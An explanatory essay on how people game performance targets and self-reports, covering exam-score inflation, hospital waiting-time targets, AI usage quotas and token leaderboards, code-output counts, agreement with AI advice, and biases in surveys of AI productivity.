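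The researchers estimated that teachers had inflated about 6% of all the exams, and about 44% of those with scores close enough to a pass mark to be worth changing. Honest correction of marking errors would not explain this, because it would lower some scores as well as raise others, and would not put most of the surplus in maths and science at exactly 65. Students could not have aimed for 65, because only the markers had the chart for converting raw marks into final scores. Tests that the state marked centrally for younger pupils showed no such surplus.

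Newspapers exposed the practice in February 2011, and that May the state told schools to stop re-marking papers that had just failed. The city then tried marking exams at central locations, using teachers from other schools, before requiring it everywhere. These steps came at different times in different schools, so their effects are visible separately:

| June exams | Rules | Manipulated share near 65, schools in the 2012 trial | Manipulated share near 65, other schools |
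|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school marks and re-marks | 73% | 62% |
| 2011 | Own school marks, no re-marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | Central marking in trial schools only | 0.4% (indistinguishable from zero) | 12% |

By June 2013 every school used central marking and the manipulation had disappeared. Dee and colleagues cannot tell whether central marking would have been enough without the ban on re-marking, because no school tried central marking alone. Still, the 2012 comparison is unusually direct evidence that changing the assessors can remove a distortion that instructing the old ones had only reduced.

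The researchers think that many teachers did this to spare students the consequences of a near miss. The teachers do not seem to have been motivated by money or by a wish to protect their schools. Manipulation was already common before the federal and city governments began judging schools by these exams. In an experiment that paid some schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets, the manipulation rate was 41% in those schools and 44% in the others. An organisation that looks for gaming only where people have bonuses would overlook this kind.

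Raising a student's score increased their chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but reduced their chance of completing the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10. Some students who would once have been given a pass now failed, retook the exam and scored 75 or more, so failing had led them to learn the material better.

### Fabricating results

Teachers can also change wrong answers to right ones. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for this in Chicago's public schools, using every answer that pupils in grades three to seven gave on a multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000. Teachers or administrators handled the answer sheets after the test, officially to erase stray marks and darken faint ones.

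One sign of cheating is a large rise in scores that soon vanishes, because a false answer teaches the child nothing. The researchers ranked each class from 0 to 1 by its pupils' gain this year, and again by the same pupils' gain in the following year. They combined the ranks as

SCORE = (this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)²

A class ranked 0.95 and then 0.10 gets 1.71, while one ranked 0.95 and then 0.60 gets only 1.06 because its pupils kept making good progress, as they might after a year with an excellent teacher.

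The other sign is identical blocks of answers, which appear when a teacher fills in the same run of questions for many pupils. Jacob and Levitt used each pupil's background and past and future scores to predict how likely the pupil was to choose each answer. They then searched every combination of pupils and consecutive questions for the block least likely to have arisen by chance. It is suspicious, for example, if fifteen weak pupils all get the last five hard questions right, but not if ten bright pupils all get five easy opening questions right.

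They added three further checks:

- how closely pupils' answers matched across the whole test, especially when the answers were unexpected
- whether the matching was concentrated in a few questions, as it would be if somebody had altered only those
- whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right, compared with others who had the same total score

Jacob and Levitt ranked classes on all four measures and added up the squares of the ranks. Neither this total nor a class's score swings could prove cheating. Among most classes the two were only weakly related, but the share with extreme score swings rose sharply among classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt used the excess over the ordinary relationship to estimate that cheating occurred in about 4–5% of classrooms a year.

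They could test this in spring 2002, when the school system let them choose classrooms to sit a second test under close supervision a few weeks after the first. According to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, there were 117 classrooms in all. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* puts the number under suspicion at 76, with the rest serving as comparisons. The reading results were as follows, in points on the test's standard scale:

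| Classrooms | Gain since 2001 on the first 2002 test | Gain since 2001 on the supervised retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains with normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The most suspicious classes lost more than half their apparent gain, while the classes with large gains and normal answers kept all of theirs. Treating every large gain as cheating would have meant accusing some of the best teachers in the city.

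Cheating also increased under pressure. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if too few pupils reached national norms in reading, and it began to hold back pupils with low scores. Cheating rose in low-achieving classrooms, where the new rules mattered most, but not in average or high-achieving ones. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat than those who tested another class. Cheating was much less common in classrooms with two grades, where a teacher would have needed two sets of answers to cheat.

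### Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

A target can improve performance even when people game it. In the early 2000s the British government set maximum waiting times for English hospitals, published star ratings and threatened to dismiss managers whose hospitals did badly. Critics called this "targets and terror". One target required emergency departments to treat and admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from about 23% in 2002 to about 5% two years later.

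Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reviewed the targets in 2006 and found many kinds of gaming. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four-hour clock started only when they came in. Some brought in extra staff while the government was measuring waits. A separate target gave ambulances eight minutes to reach life-threatening emergencies, and investigators found about a third of services had "corrected" their response times to meet it. At an eye hospital in Bristol, managers met a target for new patients by cancelling or delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost some vision as a result. Bevan and Hood accepted that services had improved in some respects, but without systematic audits nobody could tell how much of the reported improvement was real.

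Carol Propper and colleagues later made a better comparison, using Scotland, whose health service was similar but did not adopt the English regime of published ratings and penalties. Waits for planned treatment fell in England relative to Scotland. They found no evidence that patients left hospital in worse health or that hospitals neglected work the targets did not cover, although the multitask model would predict some neglect. Their findings do not rule out harm in particular places, such as Bristol.

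Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied the four-hour target in emergency departments. Departures clustered just before the four-hour mark, so the researchers used a bunching method to estimate how long patients would have stayed without the target. The target shortened affected patients' stays by about 21 minutes. Doctors also admitted more people to hospital, which looks like gaming, since admission ends the measured wait. But deaths among affected patients fell by about 14%. Comparisons between more and less severely ill patients, and between crowded and quieter times, suggest that the fall came more from shorter waits than from extra admissions. The size of the fall is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the target, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that hospitals only gamed the target.

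These studies give reasonable grounds for keeping some targets that people game. Waiting in an emergency department can harm patients, so the target measured something close to what mattered, and an easy way to shorten a wait was to treat the patient sooner. The pile-up just before four hours could include both patients whom staff had moved just to meet the target and patients who lived because a doctor saw them in time, so Gruber and colleagues needed death records.

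### Gaming that leaves no pattern

A teacher or hospital can game a measure and improve at the same time. Pupils in Chicago's most suspicious classrooms still gained 12.6 points in reading on the retest, close to the city average, so some of their progress was real even though somebody had probably inflated their scores. Sorting people into cheats and honest workers would miss this, as would discarding every suspicious result.

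The methods used to find gaming also miss much of it. Jacob and Levitt altered answers on real test papers to see how often their method would detect cheating. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, it flagged the class only 4% of the time. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it flagged just under 60% if the answers formed a block and 34% if they were scattered. It wrongly flagged a simulated good teacher with similar gains only 2% of the time. The estimate of 4–5% is therefore probably too low. It also leaves out teachers who filled in blank answers at the end with the same letter, which seemed common, because a teacher could claim to have taught this as a test-taking strategy.

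A bunching test cannot detect a distortion that does not depend on the line. If New York's teachers had added three points to every paper, the whole curve would have moved three points to the right, with no shortage or surplus of scores anywhere. Dee and colleagues say that their method could not have distinguished this from better learning. The emergency department's own records would also not show the time a patient had spent in an ambulance outside, and a nurse who relabels one return in five all year round will produce a smooth and believable record.

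## Targets for using AI or agreeing with it

Gaming is easier to see when the records contain the work itself as well as the count. Some companies set targets for how much their staff use AI, and the AI system can store everything employees type, so researchers can read what they did to reach the target. Other employers count what people produce with AI, or how often they accept its advice.

### A quota of 200 queries a month

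*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a large medical-device company in China that built an AI assistant for its sales, research, technical and office staff. It could search the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. The assistant launched on 1 March 2025, and by the end of that month only 14.8% of employees had asked it anything. The chief executive's office then ordered all non-production staff, about 5,000 people, to send it at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target once got a formal warning, and those who kept missing it were fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

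Many employees met the target and then stopped. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. They also sent many of their queries close to the deadline. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, and each of the last few days for 7–8%. Under this target, 31% of all queries were repeated or unrelated to work.

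That 31% depends on how the researchers classified the queries. They counted a query as repeated only if the same employee had already sent it, word for word, that month. To judge relevance, they had a language model sort queries into clearly work-related, weakly work-related, and personal or off-task. They gave the model the query and the employee's job, but not the date, the target in force or the employee's sales. Their examples for the model included a plan for testing a new production line, which was clearly work-related, and a groom's wedding speech, which was not. Three people also labelled 1,000 random queries. The model's agreement with the majority was 0.815 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

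The true share of padding could still be higher, because an employee who reworded an old question, or asked a sensible work question and ignored the answer, would have counted as a genuine user. It could also be lower, because some people may repeat a question hoping for a better answer, or learn to use the tool by asking it questions unrelated to work. But repetition was concentrated near the deadline and fell when the company lowered the target, so honest retries probably don't explain most of it.

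### Halving the target

In July 2025, after employees complained that 200 queries took too much time, headquarters cut the target to 100. It had not looked at what people were asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches treated the memo as a guideline and waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July and eight later in the year. The other 15 were still enforcing the old target in December.

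The bunching moved to the new target, but more people now went past it:

| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Active users who hit the target exactly | 12% | 11% |
| Active users more than 10% above the target | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

Gong and colleagues estimated the effect of the cut by comparing changes in branches that had switched with changes over the same months in branches that had not. They also looked separately at employees who had sent between 180 and 220 queries in at least one month under the old target. The figures below are changes in monthly queries per employee. The figures for the two groups are derived from the paper's estimates.

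| Type of query | All employees | Previously near 200 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −59.3 | +1.4 |
| Repeated or off-task | −26.0 | −39.3 | −12.9 |
| Work-related and not repeated | −2.7 | −20.0 | +14.3 |

Overall use fell by 30% of its average level, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. The small drop in work-related queries was not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a loss of up to 14 a month. Among employees who had been close to 200, a third of the decline came from queries that looked work-related. Some of these may have been useful questions, and others may have been padding on a work topic, which the classifier could not have recognised.

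The company recorded individual results only for its sales staff. Among more than 500 of them, monthly sales rose by about 7% after the target fell, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 15%. Salespeople may have spent less time on pointless queries, used the assistant better, or avoided a month-end rush that took time away from selling. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

A 7% rise in sales seems large for the amount of padding that disappeared. Salespeople sent about 28 fewer repeated or off-task queries a month. In the same data, each such query was associated with about 0.025% lower sales, so 28 fewer would correspond to a rise of only 0.7%. The 0.025% figure is a correlation and may understate how much padding reduces sales, but the gap is a reason to treat the size of the sales effect with caution.

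The timing of the switch was also not random. A branch that acted quickly on a vague memo may have had more attentive managers, who could have been raising sales in other ways. Before the change, employees in the branches that later switched sent an average of 88 queries a month, against 67 in the others, although a gap of that size could arise by chance among 42 branches. More reassuringly, use and sales followed similar trends in both groups before the switch. The sales staff worked in only eight branches, but leaving out any one branch barely changed the estimate. Nobody knows whether researchers, technicians or office staff also did better work.

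### The case for a usage target

The quota got people to try the tool. By the end of April 2025, a month after the order, 46% of employees had tried the assistant, and by the end of June 59.1% had. Lowering the target did not seem to put off newcomers, and first-time use rose briefly when a branch switched. Fortune (2026) quotes the analyst Gil Luria arguing that most people will not change how they work without such an incentive.

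The company imposed the quota everywhere at once, so there is no comparison group to show how many people would have tried the assistant anyway. Gong and colleagues also treat first use as experimentation, which may not have become part of anyone's regular work. Still, a jump from 15% to 46% in one month is unlikely to be a coincidence, and people have to open a tool to discover that it is useful. The quota was a reasonable way to get people to try the assistant, but a poor measure of whether it helped them. Even employees who had tried it voluntarily before the order sent fewer repeated or off-task queries once the target fell, so the higher target had led willing users to pad their counts too.

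### Token leaderboards at Amazon and Meta

Some American technology companies have counted tokens instead of queries. A token is a fragment of text, about four characters long by OpenAI's estimate, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. Employees can raise their totals by running AI agents for hours on tasks nobody needs, which people in the industry call "tokenmaxxing".

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and tracked token use on internal leaderboards, according to *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report. Employees said some colleagues were using an in-house tool called MeshClaw purely to increase their totals. Amazon's official policy was that managers should not consider AI use when evaluating performance, Maruccia reports in *Amazon employees are inflating AI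 usage to top leaderboards and impress managers*. Employees said managers looked at the numbers anyway. Such a policy doesn't remove the incentive to inflate the numbers if staff don't believe it.

Amazon closed a leaderboard called Kirorank at the end of May 2026 and gave explanations that were hard to reconcile. It officially announced that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, according to 404 Media. But Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told employees that it had been set up with good intentions and had raised costs because people inflated their use. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the leaderboard had never been an official or approved tool, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* Some employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, one of them after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough.

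A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which tracked more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the top 250 titles such as "Token Legend". It closed in April 2026, two days after the news site The Information reported on it. A message on the dashboard said it closed because its data had been shared outside the company. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that, according to Meta, the employee took it down without being asked. Meta still had a separate, official dashboard for software engineers, and had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation that year.

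Reports disagree about the 281 billion tokens attributed to the leaderboard's top user. Munis writes that this person "averaged" 281 billion within a 30-day period, without saying what the average was over, but then estimates the cost as if that were the total. At $5 per million tokens, it comes to about $1.4 million. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, says the person accounted for roughly 280 billion of the 60 trillion tokens that all employees used in the 30 days.

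The 30-day total is the more plausible reading. If the top user had used 281 billion tokens a day, the month's total would have been 8.4 trillion, or 14% of the whole company's use. That is also about nine times the pace of OpenAI's heaviest internal user, who reportedly used 210 billion tokens in one week. The dollar figures are even less certain. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* puts the company's 60 trillion tokens at $900 million, or about $15 per million tokens, which is three times the price that Munis used.

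In June 2026 Meta moved towards limiting AI use, telling about 6,000 employees in a memo that it would set budgets and spending limits and send alerts about unusual spikes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026). The memo warned that internal use was on course to cost billions, as The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing* reports, and the company planned tighter budgets from 2027. A budget discourages waste, but people can game it too, for example by avoiding AI on a hard problem where it would be worth the money.

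These accounts come largely from unnamed employees, so they are good evidence that tokenmaxxing happened, but not of how common it was. Reading the prompts could settle the question, as it did at the medical-device company. One developer told The Pragmatic Engineer that anyone who looked at the prompts of Meta's top users could see that their work was throwaway.

### Counting output

Amazon replaced Kirorank with "normalized deployments", a measure of AI-assisted code that ships, according to a Business Insider report cited by the Miami Herald. A count of finished work is harder to inflate than a count of tokens. But AI can make some kinds of output so easy to produce that the old relationship between output and value no longer holds, even if nobody games the measure.

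*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check, and merging adds them to the product. By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

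Developers do not seem to have gamed this target in the obvious way, by splitting work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the rise in pull requests. Developers did not speed up much when the goal was announced. Each one submitted about 12% more pull requests after starting to use AI, and the gain grew with further use. It is uncertain how much of the doubling AI caused, because developers chose when and how heavily to use it. The researchers' main estimate is that developers submitted about 1.5 times as many pull requests as they would have without AI, but some of their other methods give much smaller effects.

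These checks make deliberate gaming an unlikely explanation for most of the increase. He and colleagues acknowledge that the checks are less informative about the value of the code. The growth in size, in particular, is weaker evidence of value than it would have been before AI tools, which can write 61 lines almost as easily as 35.

Meanwhile, the people checking the code fell behind. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company increasingly relied on AI to review them:

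| Share of pull requests with | Early period | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The count of merged pull requests did not reflect this change. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so there was no sudden collapse in quality, but that figure would not show slower damage, such as code that nobody fully understands.

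A larger study of the coding platform GitHub shows how much the choice of count can matter. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Their estimates for people who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, shrink at each stage of production:

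| What is counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A company would report a gain of 180% if it judged the tools by commits, but 30% if it judged them by releases. This gap can arise without anyone cheating. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to bottlenecks, because people still have to review, combine and release what the AI writes.

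Even the number of releases is only an indirect measure of the outcome, which is software that people find useful. The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. A growing share failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them, and the data are not enough to tell which. The study also excludes software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit.

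### Agreement and override rates

A hospital can easily count how often staff follow or override an AI's recommendations. But high agreement may mean that the tool is good or that staff approve its recommendations without checking them.

Suppose the AI gives the intake nurse the right recommendation for 900 of 1,000 patients and the wrong one for 100. Some of the nurse's overrides fix an error, and others replace a right answer with a wrong one. The nurse could work in several ways:

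| How the nurse decides | Errors fixed | Needless overrides | Agreement | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 900 |
| Checks carefully | 60 | 30 | 91% | 930 |
| Checks, but holds back to reach 95% agreement | 35 | 15 | 95% | 920 |
| Checks, but adds overrides to reach a 15% quota | 65 | 85 | 85% | 880 |
| Overrides 90 patients at random | 9 | 81 | 91% | 828 |

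The agreement rate depends on the total number of overrides, but the benefit to patients depends on how many more overrides fix errors than are needless. A careful nurse and one who overrides at random can therefore have the same agreement rate, although the careful nurse makes 102 more right decisions.

A reward changes how sure the nurse has to be before overriding. Let p be the chance, in the nurse's judgement, that the AI is wrong about a patient. Suppose the nurse values each right decision at 1 and receives a bonus of β for each agreement. Overriding is then worth p, and agreeing is worth 1 − p + β, so the nurse overrides only if

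p > (1 + β)/2

Without a bonus, the nurse overrides whenever the AI is more likely wrong than right. With a bonus of 0.4, the nurse overrides only when more than 70% sure that the AI is wrong. With a bonus of 1, the nurse never overrides and has no reason to read the patient's notes. A heavy workload can produce the same rubber-stamping without any bonus, because agreeing takes less time than checking.

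If the hospital pays the bonus for overrides instead, perhaps to prove that humans are still in charge, the condition becomes

p > (1 − β)/2

With a bonus of 0.4, the nurse now overrides whenever there is more than a 30% chance that the AI is wrong, including when its recommendation is more than twice as likely to be right as wrong. A quota for overrides has a similar effect, and a nurse who is short of it at the end of the month will look for recommendations to override.

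Written reasons do not fully solve this, because a nurse can paste the same sentence into every record. Silence is also ambiguous, since the software reviewers who approved more code without comment may not have checked it carefully, or may have done so and found nothing wrong. To know whether agreement was justified, the hospital has to find out what happened to patients, including some on whom the nurse and the AI agreed.

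### The dispute over nH Predict

A US lawsuit concerns what may happen when an organisation expects staff to stay close to a tool's predictions. The tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. It came from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, which used it for members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare.

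In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers wanted patients' stays to remain within 3% of the tool's prediction, and later within 1%. If that is correct, it was close to a target for agreeing with the tool, and it would also have made the evidence of the tool's accuracy unreliable. When staff stop payment on the predicted day, the paid-for stay matches the prediction whether or not the patient was ready to go home, so the tool appears accurate because people followed it.

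The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used nH Predict to deny care in place of doctors' judgement, and that it disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. They also allege a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Even if that share is right, it does not establish the error rate for all denials, because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to the complaint, and people with strong cases may be more likely to do so. The error rate among the other denials could be lower or about the same.

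UnitedHealth denies the claims. It says that the tool helps staff and families plan care but does not make coverage decisions, and that those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law displaced them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, which rest on the argument that plan documents promised decisions by clinical staff or doctors. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the law permits the claims. He therefore made no finding on whether nH Predict was inaccurate, whether it replaced doctors' judgement or whether managers punished staff for disagreeing with it.

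## Why self-reported results mislead

It is easy to ask people whether an AI adviser helps them, but their answers can be wrong for several reasons. Suppose an intake nurse says that the tool saves an hour a shift. The nurse may be guessing, because nobody can work the same shift both with and without the tool. The nurse may know that the manager who bought the tool will read the answer, or may want to please whoever is asking. Or the nurse may mean only that the shift felt easier. These problems need different remedies.

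### Misjudging what would have happened without AI

A claim that AI helped compares what happened with what would have happened without it, which the person making the claim never saw. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that shows how wrong such comparisons can be. The trial was run by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. They completed 246 tasks in all, and afterwards estimated how AI had affected their speed.

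| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured effect | +19% | 119 minutes |

The measured slowdown is imprecise. One of the 16 developers, writing on domenic.me, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 40% more time. Even so, the 20% saving the developers believed in is well outside that range.

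The measured effect also depends on self-reports, because the developers logged their own time. But they could observe how long a task took, whereas to estimate the effect of AI they had to imagine doing the same task the other way. The researchers avoided this problem by comparing average times across tasks randomly assigned to two groups.

Self-interest probably doesn't explain the developers' mistake. METR paid them $150 an hour whatever the result, and the outside experts, who had done none of the work, were even further off.

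The trial is now a poor guide to what AI does for developers, because it used early-2025 tools and the developers were working on large, familiar projects with strict standards. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), which reports an earlier trial at Google, found that 96 engineers spent about 21% less time on a complex task with AI, though with a wide margin of error. METR's own late-2025 experiment, with newer tools, no longer showed a clear slowdown. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what developers believed and what the trial measured is still informative, because METR knows of no other study that collected both from the same people on the same scale.

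People can also underestimate how much something helps them. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 workers wrote a professional brief with an AI system. About half of them first used on-screen panels to set goals and divide the task into parts. An AI judge scored their briefs 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale than the other workers' briefs, and people who rated a smaller sample scored them 0.44 points higher. Yet the workers who used the panels rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. They noticed that the panels made the work longer and more demanding, but they couldn't compare their brief with the weaker one they would otherwise have written.

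People may be better at judging how well they did than at judging how much AI contributed. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 computer science students who each did one programming task with ChatGPT and one without. After each task, the students rated six aspects of their workload, including effort and their own performance, and researchers graded their code. Students who rated their performance highly tended to get better grades, and those who reported more effort tended to get worse ones. AI clearly changed the link between rating and grade for only one of the six aspects, physical demand. Students who reported high physical demand tended to get worse grades when they worked without AI, but not when they used it.

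Burelli and colleagues conclude that the gap between perception and reality is limited to particular dimensions, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. The link between self-rated performance and grades also looked weaker with AI, though the study was too small to tell whether this was chance. Such a link would remain even if every student overrated themselves by the same amount. The students also never had to estimate the effect of AI, which the developers in METR's study got wrong.

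### Answering a different question

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said their tasks would have taken 3 times as long without AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on whether the question was about value to them, their team or their managers.

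People can truthfully report that AI made them much faster even when it reduced the value of their work. Suppose an analyst spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work and 4 hours using AI to make charts that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the same output would have taken 156 hours, so the analyst can report working 3.9 times as fast. But if nobody needed the charts, the analyst did only 36 hours of useful work instead of 40. METR gives a similar example and suspects that people often answer questions about value with speed in mind.

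Small changes in wording also affected the answers. One question about value asked how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and another asked what fraction of the value would have remained. METR designed the two questions to produce roughly equivalent answers, but they did not.

Seven people claimed a gain of at least 10 times on two or more of the value questions, and METR examined their answers in detail:

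- For two of them it could see the work itself, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.
- Two others described abilities that did not match what METR knew of AI agents.
- One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was a gain in quantity or speed more than in value.
- The last two gave too little information to judge.

METR admits that this check left much room for its own bias. The survey may also be unrepresentative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. But METR confirmed none of the seven claims as a gain in value.

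Ratings of an AI system have the same problem, because "satisfied", "confident" and "effective" are different things. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) compared users' ratings with the quality of the finished work and with the amount of text they had to write and read to produce it. In travel planning, the amount of text varied about 70-fold among sessions with the same top quality score. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

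| What users rated | Correlation with quality | Correlation with cost at equal quality |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the outcome | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| Communication | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Satisfaction | 0.03 | −0.24 |
| Speed | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Effectiveness | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Confidence | 0.00 | 0.41 |

If users took cost into account, every value in the last column would be negative. Only satisfaction clearly fell as cost rose. Confidence rose with cost, perhaps because people trust a result they have worked hard for, but that finding comes from just 42 sessions. The weak correlations with quality are also weaker evidence against self-reports than they look, because an AI judge scored the work and agreed only moderately well with human graders. Still, a company could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool by asking about satisfaction in one survey and confidence in the next.

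A similar mixture of questions complicates research on AI coding assistants. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed studies of these tools and counted 187 different markers of productivity or related concepts. A typical study used about five. Results based on people's opinions were largely positive, while objective or statistically tested results included many more neutral and negative ones. This difference is consistent with people overrating AI, but that may not explain all of it, because the opinions and the objective results often came from different studies, which used different tasks and ideas of productivity.

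### Answers that serve the person giving them

People also misreport when something depends on their answers. The economists Cesar Martinelli and Susan Parker studied applications to a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor families. Applicants listed their possessions at an office, and officials later visited some of their homes. Around four in five of the visited families that owned a car had not mentioned it. The share among all applicants who owned a car was probably lower, because officials mainly visited families whose answers had qualified them for help, and hiding a car made a family more likely to qualify.

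Some answers went against the applicants' financial interest. More than a third of the visited families without a toilet said they had one, although admitting they didn't would have strengthened their case. They were apparently more worried about embarrassment than about the money. Whether people overstate or understate what they have therefore depends on which motive is stronger for that question.

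People's interests can distort their judgement even when they are trying to be accurate. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same file on a road accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement, one as the injured motorcyclist and the other as the driver. Each student also privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess. Motorcyclists guessed about $14,500 more than drivers on average, although overstating the award could only cost them the bonus. When students learned their role only after reading the file, the gap was about half as large and far fewer negotiations failed.

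A manager who championed an AI tool is in a similar position to the motorcyclists, and may in good faith report mixed results as encouraging. A nurse who expects the tool to replace some staff has the opposite interest. METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers about the value of AI, instead of the workers who use it, because managers and researchers may have a better view of what the work is worth. That advice makes sense for managers who had no part in choosing the tool, but if they helped choose it, their better knowledge may not make up for their stake in the answer.

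### Answers meant to please the asker

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good, which vary with the setting. Students may hide their use of AI if their university frowns on it, and employees may exaggerate theirs if their company ranks them by it. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas found that about 60% of students at one university said they used AI, but the students thought that about 90% of their peers did. Some of this gap may come from students overestimating their peers' use, but a gap would also appear if many students were reluctant to admit their own.

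A related problem, experimenter demand, arises when people guess what a researcher hopes to find and help to produce it. A nurse who fills in a survey titled "How AI is improving triage" can easily guess that the researcher hopes for favorable answers. Unlike in social desirability, the nurse may give those answers only to be useful to the researcher, not to look good.

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth (2018) test how much participants' guesses about what researchers want could affect their answers. They tell one random group that the researchers expect or want high answers, and another that they expect or want low ones. If these hints affect people at least as strongly as their own guesses would, and people don't deliberately defy the hints, the average answer people would give without hints or guesses must lie between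 the two groups' averages.

Suppose a hospital asks its nurses to rate a new tool and an old one out of 10, with these hints:

| | Average after a hint to rate low | Average after a hint to rate high |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Old tool | 5.9 | 6.3 |

If a wish to please the hospital raised the new tool's rating and lowered the old one's, the new tool's advantage could be as small as 6.7 − 6.3 = 0.4. The largest possible advantage is 7.1 − 5.9 = 1.2. Since even the smallest is positive, a wish to please cannot by itself explain the new tool's lead. If the smallest had been negative, the hospital could not have ruled out this explanation.

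De Quidt and colleagues tried the method on 11 standard tasks from economics experiments. When they merely told people what result the researchers expected, the high and low averages differed by only about 0.13 standard deviations. When they asked people to do them a favour, the difference was about 0.6. They concluded that demand effects are usually modest. That is reassuring for anonymous online experiments like most of theirs, but less so when a nurse's employer is asking the questions. The method also doesn't address self-interest or honest misjudgement, since a nurse who sincerely overrates the tool will do so under either hint.

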